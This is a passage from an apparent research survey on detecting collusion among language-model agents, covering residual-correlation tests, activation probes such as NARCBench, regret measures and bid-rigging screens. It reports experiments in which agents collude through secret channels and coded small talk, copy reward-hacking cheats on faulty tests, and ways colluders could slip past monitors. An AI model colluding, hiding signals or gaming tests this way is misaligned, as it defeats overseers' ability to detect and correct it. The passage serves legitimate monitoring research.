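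Subtracting the correct answer from every agent's output can create correlation instead of removing it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models from different companies forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and the outcome is the same for every model. Even if two forecasters picked probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 on events with even odds. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models' forecasts depend on one another. Subtracting a prediction of each agent's output, instead of the correct answer, avoids this problem.

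### Bidding agents on the same and different models

Bids have no correct answer to subtract. Xu and colleagues created sixty bidding agents by running 20 models from 19 developers under three prompts each. The agents bid in 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Of the 1,770 pairs of agents, 60 shared a model and 1,710 did not.

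The six features of each order were size, volatility, urgency, complexity, the number of competing bidders and the quoted spread. Of the three auditors, A used a linear formula in size and volatility, B used a linear formula in all six features, and C, the strongest, added squares and pairwise products. The table shows the average correlation between residuals.

| Temperature | Same model, A | Same model, B | Same model, C | Different models, A | Different models, C |
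|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.147 | 0.084 | 0.070 | 0.033 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.110 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.023 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.066 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 0.028 | 0.007 | −0.008 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | 0.028 | 0.006 | −0.004 | 0.011 | −0.001 |

Auditor C measures almost no dependence between different models at any temperature. For pairs of agents on the same model, its 95 percent confidence interval is 0.030 to 0.078 at temperature 0.3 but includes zero at the other four temperatures. The evidence that a shared model creates dependence beyond the task therefore comes mainly from temperature 0.3.

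The evidence that temperature matters is stronger. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the temperature labels within each developer's results, a decline as steep as the real one occurred with probability 0.002 under auditor C. A likely reason for the decline is that higher temperatures add random variation that the agents do not share. The spread of the bids rose from 10.1 at the lowest temperature to 18.1 at the highest. If the shared part of the bids had stayed the same size, this increase alone would have cut the correlation to about a third of its value at the lowest temperature.

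Temperature does not have this effect on every task. When Kohli raised the judges' temperature from 0 to 0.5, their average correlation barely changed, from 0.391 to 0.393. Confusing items caused most of the judges' errors, and adding a little randomness to each vote did not change which items were confusing.

The choice of auditor can determine whether an honest group passes the test. With 60 agents and 200 rounds, the sum test needs an excess of about 0.49 to raise an alarm. At temperature 0.3, auditor A's average correlations add up to an excess of at least 1.6, so the test would usually flag these honest agents. If every same-model pair had auditor C's average correlation, the excess would be 0.17, and the test would raise an alarm about 14 percent of the time.

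### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Agents that can see one another's work may become dependent without planning to coordinate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but 7 percent of agents working alone cheated this way. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work.

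Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

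The neighbours of one cheater can all cheat in the same round without exchanging a message, so their columns in the auditor's table become correlated. An operator would want to know about this cheating because it is harmful, but should respond to it differently than to collusion, since the agents have not agreed on anything. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 percent instead of 30, while looking for a secret channel would have found nothing.

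If the auditor has the shared record, the prediction can account for what each agent saw. In one experiment with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the rate of cheating rose from 44 percent when the agent saw no accepted cheat to 96 percent when it saw one and 100 percent when it saw three. Subtracting these rates would remove much of the dependence that imitation creates, but it would also remove dependence created by collusion that the agents had arranged through the same record.

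Shared instructions can also create dependence. Among agents that could not see a teammate's work, 30 of 68 cheated when one sentence in their instructions said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. If an operator included that sentence on only some tasks, all the agents would cheat more on those tasks.

It is hard to know how common such imitation is in deployed systems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The effect also varied greatly between models and problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 submissions for a second problem in the network experiments contained a cheat.

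### Why no test is valid for every honest group

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that when the task is described by a continuous variable, no test can detect any collusion while keeping its false alarm rate within the stated limit for every way honest agents might respond to the task. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent for every conditionally independent distribution, its power is at most 5 percent against every dependent one, whatever the sample size.

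Suppose each task has a difficulty score with unlimited decimal places. Two honest agents could, in principle, both base their outputs on the digits from the tenth decimal onwards. Their outputs are independent given the exact score. But no score repeats, so to the auditor the outputs look as if they depend on a shared random signal, just as they would if the agents were colluding. A test that rarely flags these honest agents must also rarely flag agents that collude this way.

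Real agents are unlikely to behave this way, and the auditor can make progress by ruling it out. The theorem does not apply if the task variable takes only a few values, such as "easy" and "hard". The auditor can then test independence within each category and combine the results. The theorem also does not apply if the auditor knows how one agent's outputs are distributed on each task.

With continuous features, the auditor can assume that similar tasks lead to similar behaviour and shuffle outputs only among similar tasks. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) gives conditions under which this works, and Kohli's shuffling within levels of difficulty is a simple version. If the groups of tasks are too broad, some of the task's effect remains, and if they are too narrow, there is little to shuffle. A later paper with the same main title, *Local permutation tests for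 conditional independence* (2026), explains that the method controls false alarms only approximately, because tasks within a group still differ.

Shah and Peters recommend testing the correlation between residuals. For two agents, the false alarm rate approaches its stated value if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of tasks. If both predictions miss the same feature, and it explains 1 percent of the variance of each agent's residuals, the residuals have a false correlation of 0.01. This is far below the chance variation of 0.1 with 100 tasks, but about three standard deviations from zero with 100,000.

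More data can therefore make the test less reliable. For a kernel-based test, *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) shows that a false alarm becomes almost certain if the data keep growing while the prediction error stays fixed. An auditor who tests repeatedly as a log grows faces the same problem. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) limits the extra false alarms over a finite period if the predictions are accurate enough.

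Correlation is less sensitive than measures such as Hoeffding's D, which is an advantage when hard tasks make honest agents' outputs more variable. A test based on Hoeffding's D would eventually flag their residuals as dependent, but Shah and Peters' test would not, because it uses only the residuals' covariance, scaled by how much their products vary.

### Choosing an honest baseline

Auditor C's results suggest that a richer model of the task is the best option for detecting weak collusion, but in a large group even a small omission from the model can cause a false alarm. With 200 agents and 100 tasks, the sum test has about a 50 percent chance of a false alarm if the model misses a feature that explains just 1.3 percent of the variance of every agent's residuals. Any task feature the auditor adds could also be one that colluders use as their signal.

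Xu and colleagues propose comparing each pair with a reference population of honest pairs. For a 5 percent false alarm rate per pair, the threshold is the correlation that only 5 percent of honest pairs exceed. To control false alarms across all pairs together, the auditor instead uses the distribution of the largest correlation. The auditor does not need to explain why honest agents are dependent. However, the threshold stops falling once there are enough rounds to measure each correlation precisely. Collusion weaker than ordinary honest dependence therefore stays undetected however long the auditor watches, which can be a serious limitation in real auctions.

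The reference pairs must resemble the suspects, so two agents on one model should be compared with honest agents that also share a model. Even among such pairs, the average correlation under auditor C at temperature 0.3 ranged from −0.05 for one developer to 0.17 for another. With only 200 rounds, chance could produce most of that range, so estimating a reliable threshold would require longer runs. Undetected colluders in the reference population would also raise the threshold.

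Another option is to calibrate on whole runs known to be honest. The auditor computes the test statistic for each honest run and raises an alarm if the audited run's value is higher than all but a few of them. A 5 percent test needs at least 19 honest runs. If an honest audited run would be interchangeable with the others, the false alarm rate is correct whatever the dependence within a run, including dependence between rounds.

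Dependence without collusion is easier to measure in language models than in people, because the auditor can run fresh copies of each agent separately on the same tasks. For 200 agents and 100 tasks, 19 runs require 380,000 outputs. But separate copies cannot imitate one another, so if the real agents share a record, the copies must share one too.

The calibration runs must also use the same settings as the runs being audited. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. The 95 percent confidence interval for the original setting runs from about 0.36 to 0.42, so an auditor who had calibrated on that setting could mistake the effect of the new prompt for coordination. The auditor must also have reason to believe that the calibration runs were honest, which is hard to establish if agents behave differently when they recognise a test.

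Even a perfectly calibrated test loses power when honest agents are dependent. Suppose 200 agents share a base model and every honest pair has a correlation of 0.05 because of one common factor. With 100 tasks, the standard deviation of the sum test's total rises from 2 to about 18, because the common factor's strength varies by chance from run to run. Sixteen colluders would then need a correlation of about 0.5, instead of 0.17, to have a 50% chance of being detected. The maximum test loses much less power, since its threshold rises only from 0.47 to about 0.51.

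The auditor can recover most of the sum test's power against these 16 colluders by first subtracting the average output of all agents running on that model, but this would hide collusion by a much larger group.

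## Experiments with agents that do collude

To measure a test's power, researchers need groups in which they know who is colluding. They usually create these groups by instructing some agents to collude. Most of these experiments measure how suspicious each agent looks or how much the colluders gain, and few test whether the agents' outputs depend on one another.

### Mutual information between players' moves

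Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, did test for dependence. They used the mutual information between players' actions, which for two players' moves X and Y is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

Mutual information compares the joint distribution of the two players' moves with the product of the marginals and is zero only when the moves are independent. It suits moves such as rock, paper and scissors, which have no natural order and so cannot be ranked.

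Suppose two players each choose equally often among three moves. They secretly agree to make the same move in a fifth of the rounds and play independently in the rest. They then match in 47 percent of rounds instead of 33 percent, and their mutual information is 0.055 bits, out of a possible 1.58. If an auditor estimates mutual information from the move frequencies observed over 100 rounds, the estimate for two independent players averages about 0.03 bits. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate flags estimates above 0.068 bits, and would detect the colluding pair a little more than half the time.

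Bonjour and colleagues found that mutual information could detect varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The method also worked in poker, which is harder because players act in turn and hide their cards. Even without collusion, poker players' actions share some mutual information, because an honest player may fold in response to an opponent's raise.

Like other pairwise measures, mutual information cannot detect an XOR triple. It can also miss collusion that depends on threats if the auditor compares only moves from the same round. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proves, for a class of two-player games, that a player who sustains collusion by threatening punishment must behave differently after the other player defects than after it cooperates. The auditor has to compare one player's moves with the other's previous moves to detect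 this difference, and cannot detect it if neither player ever defects.

### Suspicion scores from inside the model

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark for detecting collusion among language-model agents from their activations. In its main task, a committee of four agents discusses two options, such as which patient should receive a liver, and then votes. In the collusion runs, two agents have secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. Rose and colleagues kept the 36 of 50 collusion runs in which both colluders voted for that option and showed some sign of coordinating, along with 50 honest runs. They trained a linear probe to separate colluders from honest agents, and the probe gives each agent a suspicion score.

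They then applied the probe, without retraining it, to 72 runs of six other tasks, including code review and stock recommendations, and to 40 runs of blackjack. In half of the blackjack runs, one agent counts cards and passes the count to a partner through small talk, using a code that the two invent before each game. The partner bets more when the count is favourable.

A likelihood-ratio test is the most powerful choice when the auditor knows exactly how scores behave with and without collusion. The auditor doesn't know this here, because "some group colludes" is a composite hypothesis, which covers every possible group and signal strength. Rose and colleagues therefore use the generalised likelihood ratio, which takes the group and strength that best explain the scores. They derive two statistics from it, assuming that the agents' scores are independent and normal with standard deviation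 σ.

Peak Suspicion is the highest score, $s_{[1]}$. It assumes that one colluder's score is raised by an unknown amount above a known honest average μ. The best explanation always picks the top-scoring agent, and if its score is above μ, the log-likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{(s_{[1]}-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Deception Split assumes that two of the four agents collude, that both of their scores rise by the same amount, and that the auditor does not know μ. It is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest,

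$$S=\tfrac12\big(s_{[1]}+s_{[2]}\big)-\tfrac12\big(s_{[3]}+s_{[4]}\big),$$

and the log-likelihood ratio is $S^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

Rose and colleagues also tried three heuristics. The Asymmetry Probe is a classifier that uses the variance, range and mean of the scores, together with Deception Split. Sorted Concatenation joins the agents' activation vectors end to end, from most to least suspicious, and trains a classifier on the result. Activation Alignment averages the cosine similarity between each pair of agents' activation vectors.

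The table shows each method's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest run. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first number in each cell is the average over all tasks except blackjack, and the second is for blackjack.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
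| Deception Split | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

GPT-OSS-20B produced usable collusion runs on only three of the six other tasks.

On blackjack, the best method for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00, but no method was best for every model and task. Activation Alignment was the only one that worked well on blackjack with GPT-OSS-20B, yet it was no better than chance on the other tasks with Qwen3-32B. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is most powerful against every alternative and think none is likely to exist, because the best test depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signal is. Choosing between the sum and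 maximum tests involves a similar trade-off.

A method with a high AUROC can also miss most collusion when its false alarm rate is kept low. With Llama-3.1-70B and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the best method caught only 38 percent of the collusion runs on the other tasks. Activation Alignment caught every blackjack collusion run at that rate, but there were only 20 honest blackjack runs from which to estimate the rate. Even if none of them raised an alarm, the actual rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent.

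Adding honest agents made detection harder on tasks other than blackjack. With Qwen3-32B and two colluders, Peak Suspicion's AUROC on those tasks fell from 0.84 with four agents to 0.51 with eight, while on blackjack it stayed at 1.00. A likely reason for the drop is that with six honest agents instead of two, there is a greater chance that at least one scores higher than the colluders.

### Pooling scores is not a test of independence

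In the model behind Peak Suspicion and Deception Split, the agents' scores are independent even when agents collude. Collusion raises the colluders' average scores, which changes their marginal distributions. The statistics pool this evidence across agents, but each colluder's scores would look suspicious on their own.

A test of independence checks whether agents' scores vary together across runs. If the same two agents colluded in every run, collusion would raise their scores by a constant amount, which creates no correlation, so the test's power would equal its size. If they colluded in half of the runs, and this raised their scores by two standard deviations, both would score high in the same runs and their scores would have a correlation of 0.5, which the test could detect.

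Pooling fails against the colluders in Xu and colleagues' theorem, whose marginal distributions are the same as those of honest agents. Suppose an auditor sets Peak Suspicion to raise false alarms in 5 percent of runs with four honest agents. If two agents' scores always match but each keeps its honest distribution, Peak Suspicion flags only 3.8 percent of runs, because there are now three separate chances of a high score instead of four.

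Activation Alignment compares agents with one another, but only within a single run. Honest agents on the same model can have similar activations in every run even if those activations don't vary together from run to run.

Pooling has a computational advantage when the auditor does not know how many agents collude. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* scores each possible group C by how far its average score $\bar{s}_C$ exceeds the average of the other agents, $\bar{s}_{\text{rest}}$:

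$$\frac{\bar{s}_C-\bar{s}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1/|C|+1/|\text{rest}|}}.$$

For two colluders among four agents, this is the same as Deception Split. The best group of any given size consists of the top-scoring agents, so with 200 agents the auditor has to check only 199 groups. The auditor can't narrow the search this way when looking for the group with the highest internal correlation.

Rose and colleagues measured one kind of dependence in the agents' outputs, to check whether the blackjack schemes worked. The partner's bets had an average correlation of 0.42 with the card count, while the other players' bets had correlations near zero. Each game had only eight hands, so the correlation in a single game would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 by chance alone. Averaging over 20 games reduces this to about 0.09, so the partner's correlation is clearly above chance.

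However, a test of independence between the players' bets would probably have missed these colluders. The card counter had instructions to bet $15 to $25 whatever the count, so there was little to make the two colluders' bets move together. One agent's bets depended on the other's words, which were in a code that changed every game.

An auditor who sees the cards could instead correlate each player's bets with the count, but this would also flag an honest player who counts cards alone. Subtracting the effect of public information from the bets, as is usually advised, would remove the evidence of collusion here, because the count comes from visible cards.

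### Three pitfalls in testing collusion probes

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, published in November 2026, argues that near-perfect probe results can be misleading. Its experiments reuse NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios, with three to eight agents, and add a code review task, for almost 4,000 runs. They examine three pitfalls, called outcome leakage, instruction presence and the public-record ceiling.

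Outcome leakage occurs when a monitor scores a run after the vote. Researchers often count collusion as successful only if the colluders voted for their target, so the vote reveals whether a run counts as successful collusion. A rule that flags any run with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote. The AUROC of language models that read the transcript fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they scored runs before the vote.

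According to the paper, NARCBench's committee task has the same problem. Rose and colleagues' description is less clear. They say in one place that they took activations from the discussion rounds before the vote, and in another that they took them from the final recommendation. On the other tasks they used each agent's final response, which can include its verdict. Leakage is less of a concern for blackjack because it has no vote and Rose and colleagues kept the games in which the scheme failed.

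The instruction to collude is a more damaging confound. Every colluder in NARCBench had been told to collude, and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction instead of the collusion. To check this, the researchers gave some agents the same instruction plus a note saying that the agent had decided to refuse. A probe trained as in NARCBench did no better than chance at separating colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A reimplementation of AcMAS, another activation-based detector, flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of refusers.

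A probe trained with refusers among the honest examples separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. When the researchers removed the instruction and private messages and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In three further settings, with another task or other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Removing the instruction also gives the probe inputs unlike its training data, which could explain part of the drop.

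NARCBench's colluders have secret instructions in every task, including blackjack. The blackjack results of 0.99 to 1.00 may therefore mostly show that probes can detect which agents received those instructions. It is uncertain how much this affects the blackjack results, because the researchers did not repeat that task. A probe that detects secret instructions is still useful if an attacker has planted them, but it may miss agents that start colluding on their own.

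The public record limits how well monitors that read only the conversation can detect collusion, which affects comparisons with probes. In 57 percent of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Even a classifier given the option each agent had publicly supported in each round caught only 5 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false alarm rate. The best probe caught 86 percent, but it had access to activations that reflect the private instruction, so the gap does not show that text monitors interpret the conversation poorly.

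A text monitor's ability to detect collusion also depends on the examples it is given. On NARCBench's blackjack task, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of 20 collusion runs when given examples from the committee task, and all 20 when given examples of card counting. It raised no false alarms in either case.

Some signal remains after these controls. In one experiment, all the selected agents received the same invitation to collude, and each chose whether to join. A probe trained on their choices separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. The best version of the probe caught 45 percent of collusion attempts when used to monitor committee runs, at a 1 percent false alarm rate.

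In another experiment, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model's weights, so no prompt mentioned it. The probe trained with refusers distinguished these agents from agents trained on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the original benchmark's alarm threshold, it also flagged 21 percent of the runs with agents trained on honest replies.

### Collusion that nobody instructed

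Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on agents they had not instructed to collude. Two agents reviewed each other's work, but a software bug kept them from sending each other enough information for a proper review. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion. Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods were close to chance. The agents explicitly mentioned the collusion in their justifications or reflections in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues caution that some of these agents may simply have shown poor judgement.

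*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports a different pattern on released runs from the study that introduced this task. Its probe did no better than chance, but a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. Reading the agents' messages to each other may therefore reveal collusion that their explanations do not.

In a second experiment, Rose and colleagues gave agents a shared message board on which they could ask for and post exploits. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution, which was too few to judge the probes.

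### Measuring what the colluders gain

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measured the agents' rewards instead of their activations. Their agents cooperate on tasks such as assigning software tickets, scheduling meetings and transferring patients between hospitals. The researchers know how much reward $r_i$ each agent i earns from any combination of actions, so they can calculate what it would have earned by acting differently. An agent's regret is

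$$\delta_i(x)=\max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i',x_{-i})-r_i(x),$$

where x is the actual combination of actions, $x_i'$ is an alternative for agent i, and $x_{-i}$ is what the others did. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. A positive value means that the members came closer to their own best outcomes than everyone else did.

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two agents a secret channel and comparing the results with runs in which all agents shared one public channel. The two agents' advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models when they had instructions to maximise their joint reward, and in 11 when they had no such instructions. Random changes would produce 15 or more increases 1 percent of the time and 11 or more about a third of the time, so the count of 11 alone is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion.

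A language model also rated the agents' conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. When the agents were not instructed to collude, the rating rose by at least one point for only 2 models. Some agents gained an advantage without discussing collusion, while others planned to collude but did not act on the plan. An auditor can therefore reach different conclusions from the agents' conversations than from their actions.

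Poor overall performance is not a reliable sign of collusion either. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent that controlled shared resources. When these coalitions pursued their own reward, their members usually benefited, but the hospitals' overall regret was no higher than without collusion.

Regret does not measure dependence, because two agents can gain at others' expense by chance and coordinated agents can fail to gain anything. Its advantage is that an auditor can calculate it from a single task, while a correlation needs many. But the auditor must know the rewards, and Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows which agents form the coalition. An auditor who had to search for the coalition would need to correct for that search.

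Researchers had used gains to detect collusion before language-model agents existed. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* summarises the colluding players' advantage in a "collusion table", without assuming any particular pattern of behaviour. Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, considered a regulator who does not know what pricing agents are trying to maximise. Their method tests whether the agents behave competitively, which is also different from testing whether their prices are independent.

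### The missing experiment

None of these experiments applies a high-dimensional rank test to the outputs of colluding language models, and neither Rose and colleagues nor *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* describes such a test when reviewing related work. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector that would combine mutual information, permutation tests and other signals, but the reported results are placeholders. The detector would measure mutual information between an agent's output and an outcome, such as who wins an auction, not between two agents' outputs.

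NARCBench's data would not fill this gap. Most runs have only four agents, and each committee scenario appears once per condition, with newly named agents. The votes would not help either, because both colluders always voted for the worse option in the collusion runs that Rose and colleagues kept, so their columns would never vary.

In a direct experiment, 200 monitors could each give a numerical risk score to the same 100 code submissions. The same agents would collude throughout a run, but only on submissions they select through a private channel. The researchers would vary the size of the colluding group from 2 to 50 agents and the share of submissions on which it acts. They would apply the sum, maximum and combined tests to the residuals, with thresholds from separate honest runs on the same models and prompts. One group could follow an XOR rule, to check whether joint measures detect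 what the pairwise tests miss.

The experiment should also include agents that refuse to collude and agents that use the private channel for harmless coordination. The refusers should raise few extra alarms, because the tests use outputs and not prompts, but harmless coordination could raise many. Applying probes and regret measures to the same runs would show whether dependence tests catch colluders that the other methods miss.

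With 100 runs per condition, an estimated power of 50 percent would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. Generating new outputs for every run would take 2 million scores per condition. If honest agents cannot see the colluders' scores, the researchers could reuse stored honest runs and generate only the colluders' columns, or 160,000 scores per condition for 16 colluders.

The main unknown is how strongly colluding language models' outputs would be correlated. The blackjack partners' bets had a correlation of only 0.42 with the card count, even though the partners had agreed on a code in advance. If two monitors' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42, the maximum test would detect the pair only about a quarter of the time with 200 agents and 100 tasks.

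## Observations of real auctions and deployed agents

For more than twenty years, economists have tested whether bids are independent, mostly to find construction firms that rig public contracts. Their data include a cartel that turned itself in, so they can check whether the test would have caught it.

### Road repairs in the American Midwest

In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) studied seal coating contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. Seal coating extends the life of a road, and each contract went to the lowest bidder. There was some reason to suspect collusion, because the owner of the largest company (firm 2) had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s, and the owners of firms 1 and 5 had paid fines for rigging bids with firm 2.

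In their model, a competing firm knows its own costs but not its rivals', so bids should be independent once the auditor accounts for all public information about costs. They divided each bid by the government engineer's cost estimate and predicted this ratio from the firm's distance to the site, its spare capacity, its experience in that state, and its rivals' location and capacity. The regression also had a separate constant for each contract, which absorbs anything that raises or lowers all bids on that contract.

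For each pair of firms, they then computed the correlation r between residuals on the n contracts for which both had bid, and converted it to

$$z=\frac{\sqrt{n-3}}{2}\,\log\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which is roughly standard normal if the firms are independent. Of 23 pairs, four had a z beyond ±1.96, the cutoff for a 5 percent test of one pair. About one would do so by chance. The strongest evidence was against firms 2 and 4, with a correlation of −0.52 over 67 contracts and a z of −4.66. Bajari and Ye set the other three pairs aside because they seldom bid against each other. One of those was firms 1 and 2, which had rigged bids together in the past and whose z of −3.32 passes even a threshold corrected for 23 comparisons.

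Phony bidding would produce a negative correlation, since one firm must bid high whenever its partner is meant to win, but the regression may have produced much of the correlation observed here. Including a separate constant for each contract has the same effect as subtracting the contract's average bid, and there were only about three bids per contract. Honest firms with equally variable bids would then have residual correlations of around −0.4. The observed correlation was −0.52 over 67 contracts, and chance could explain the difference.

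Their other test was for exchangeability, meaning that firms with the same costs and rivals bid the same way. Members of a cartel may fail it because they do not compete hard against each other. Only firms 2 and 5 failed, with a p-value of 0.004, or about 0.09 after correcting for 23 pairs.

Bajari and Ye investigated the two suspicious pairs further. They asked two industry insiders what profit margins were typical, and calculated what margins the bids would imply if either pair were colluding. Those margins were implausibly high, so they estimated the probability of competition to be close to 1. However, both insiders worked for one of the eleven largest firms, whose conduct the study examined.

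An early version of Bajari and Ye's regression left out each firm's experience in the state, and many pairs of firms failed the tests. When Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately pointed out that firms need to know local regulations. Adding experience in the state to the regression removed most of the failures. An auditor of AI agents can also leave out a relevant variable, and may have no one to ask about what is missing.

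### A cartel that mostly passed

The results of these tests do not prove either collusion or competition. Bajari and Ye note that a cartel could pass if every member multiplied its competitive bid by 1.1. Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, found that a real cartel passed most of the tests without using this method.

From 1999 to 2005, every road construction firm in the Swiss canton of Ticino belonged to a cartel that rigged every contract. Members met each week, chose a winner and agreed on the higher "cover bids" that the others would submit. When the cartel ended, prices fell to 25 to 30 percent below the engineers' estimates. Because all the firms were colluding, every pair of them should have failed a test of independence.

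| Contracts included | Pairs failing the independence test | Pairs failing the exchangeability test |
|---|---|---|
| All, during the cartel | 15 of 133 (11%) | 42 of 133 (32%) |
| All, after the cartel | 7 of 47 (15%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| During the cartel, neither firm won | 14 of 96 (15%) | 19 of 96 (20%) |
| During the cartel, one of the two won | 24 of 35 (69%) | Not tested |

The independence test flagged a slightly larger share of pairs after the cartel had ended than while it was operating.

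A maximum test would have missed the cartel, because with 133 pairs it needs a z beyond about ±3.56, and the largest z in Imhof's results, in magnitude, is −3.22. A sum test would have raised an alarm, because the squares of the 133 z values add up to about 198. For independent pairs, that sum would average 133, with a standard deviation of about 16. But Imhof's regression has a constant for each contract. With about six bids per contract, these constants alone could add roughly 80 to the sum for honest firms, so the alarm would be weak evidence.

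Imhof argues that two kinds of dependence cancelled out. Firms 9 and 15 both bid on 62 contracts, and their residuals had an overall correlation of −0.06. The correlation was 0.35 on the 50 contracts where both submitted cover bids for another firm, and −0.89 on the 12 that one of them won, because the winner bid low and the other bid high. A test that assumes one joint distribution for all rows averages over these differences in the firms' roles.

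The cartel's rules probably also helped it pass the test. It assigned contracts largely by spare capacity and location, which the regression also uses to predict honest bids. By subtracting those predictions, the auditor therefore removed part of the collusion's effect on bids along with the effect of costs.

The version of the test in the last row of the table does not solve the problem, because honest firms would often fail it too. It uses only contracts that one of the two firms won, so on each contract one of them bid low and the other did not. For six honest bidders with independent, normally distributed bids, this selection and the contract constants together produce a correlation of about −0.64. The cartel's correlations were mostly stronger than that, so some real signal probably remains, but the 69 percent overstates how well the test could detect collusion.

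### Screens that have caught cartels

Simpler statistics did better in Ticino. Cover bids tended to lie close together, with the winning bid about 5 percent below them. Imhof used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the bids on a contract divided by their average) and a measure of how far the winning bid is from the others. Together they flagged 82 percent of the cartel's contracts. Like the goodness-of-fit test for agents that act only once, they can be computed from a single row of data and are used to detect outputs that lie too close together.

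These screens have also led to a prosecution. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017), in *Screening for Bid-rigging*, applied several of them to Swiss road contracts with no prior information about collusion, and the results pointed to a cartel in the region of See-Gaster. The Swiss competition authority opened an investigation in 2013, based mainly on the statistics, and fined eight firms a total of 5 million francs in 2016 (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020, *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*).

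Honest bidders weaken the signal, as they do in tests of independence. Wallimann and colleagues added three simulated competitive bids to each of the Ticino cartel's contracts, and the two screens then flagged only 15 percent of those contracts. They did better by computing screens for every group of three or four bids on a contract and training a classifier on the results. In two real Swiss cartels that sometimes faced outsiders, the classifier was correct for 67 to 84 percent of contracts, depending on how many outsiders bid.

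*Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (Imhof and Wallimann, 2021) follows groups of three firms across all the contracts on which they bid together. In data from Switzerland, Japan and Italy, its classifiers labelled about 90 percent of groups correctly. However, half of the groups in the data were colluding, and the share is likely to be much smaller in real markets. If 2 percent of groups collude and the classifier mislabels 10 percent of both colluding and competing groups, only about one in six flagged groups is actually colluding.

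These successes are consistent with the proof by Xu and colleagues that single-agent audits can be powerless, because the screens compare several firms' bids on the same contract. They accept that some screens have real power against bidders who are not competing, but are concerned about how far honest bidders depart from independence.

### Honest dependence in a live auction

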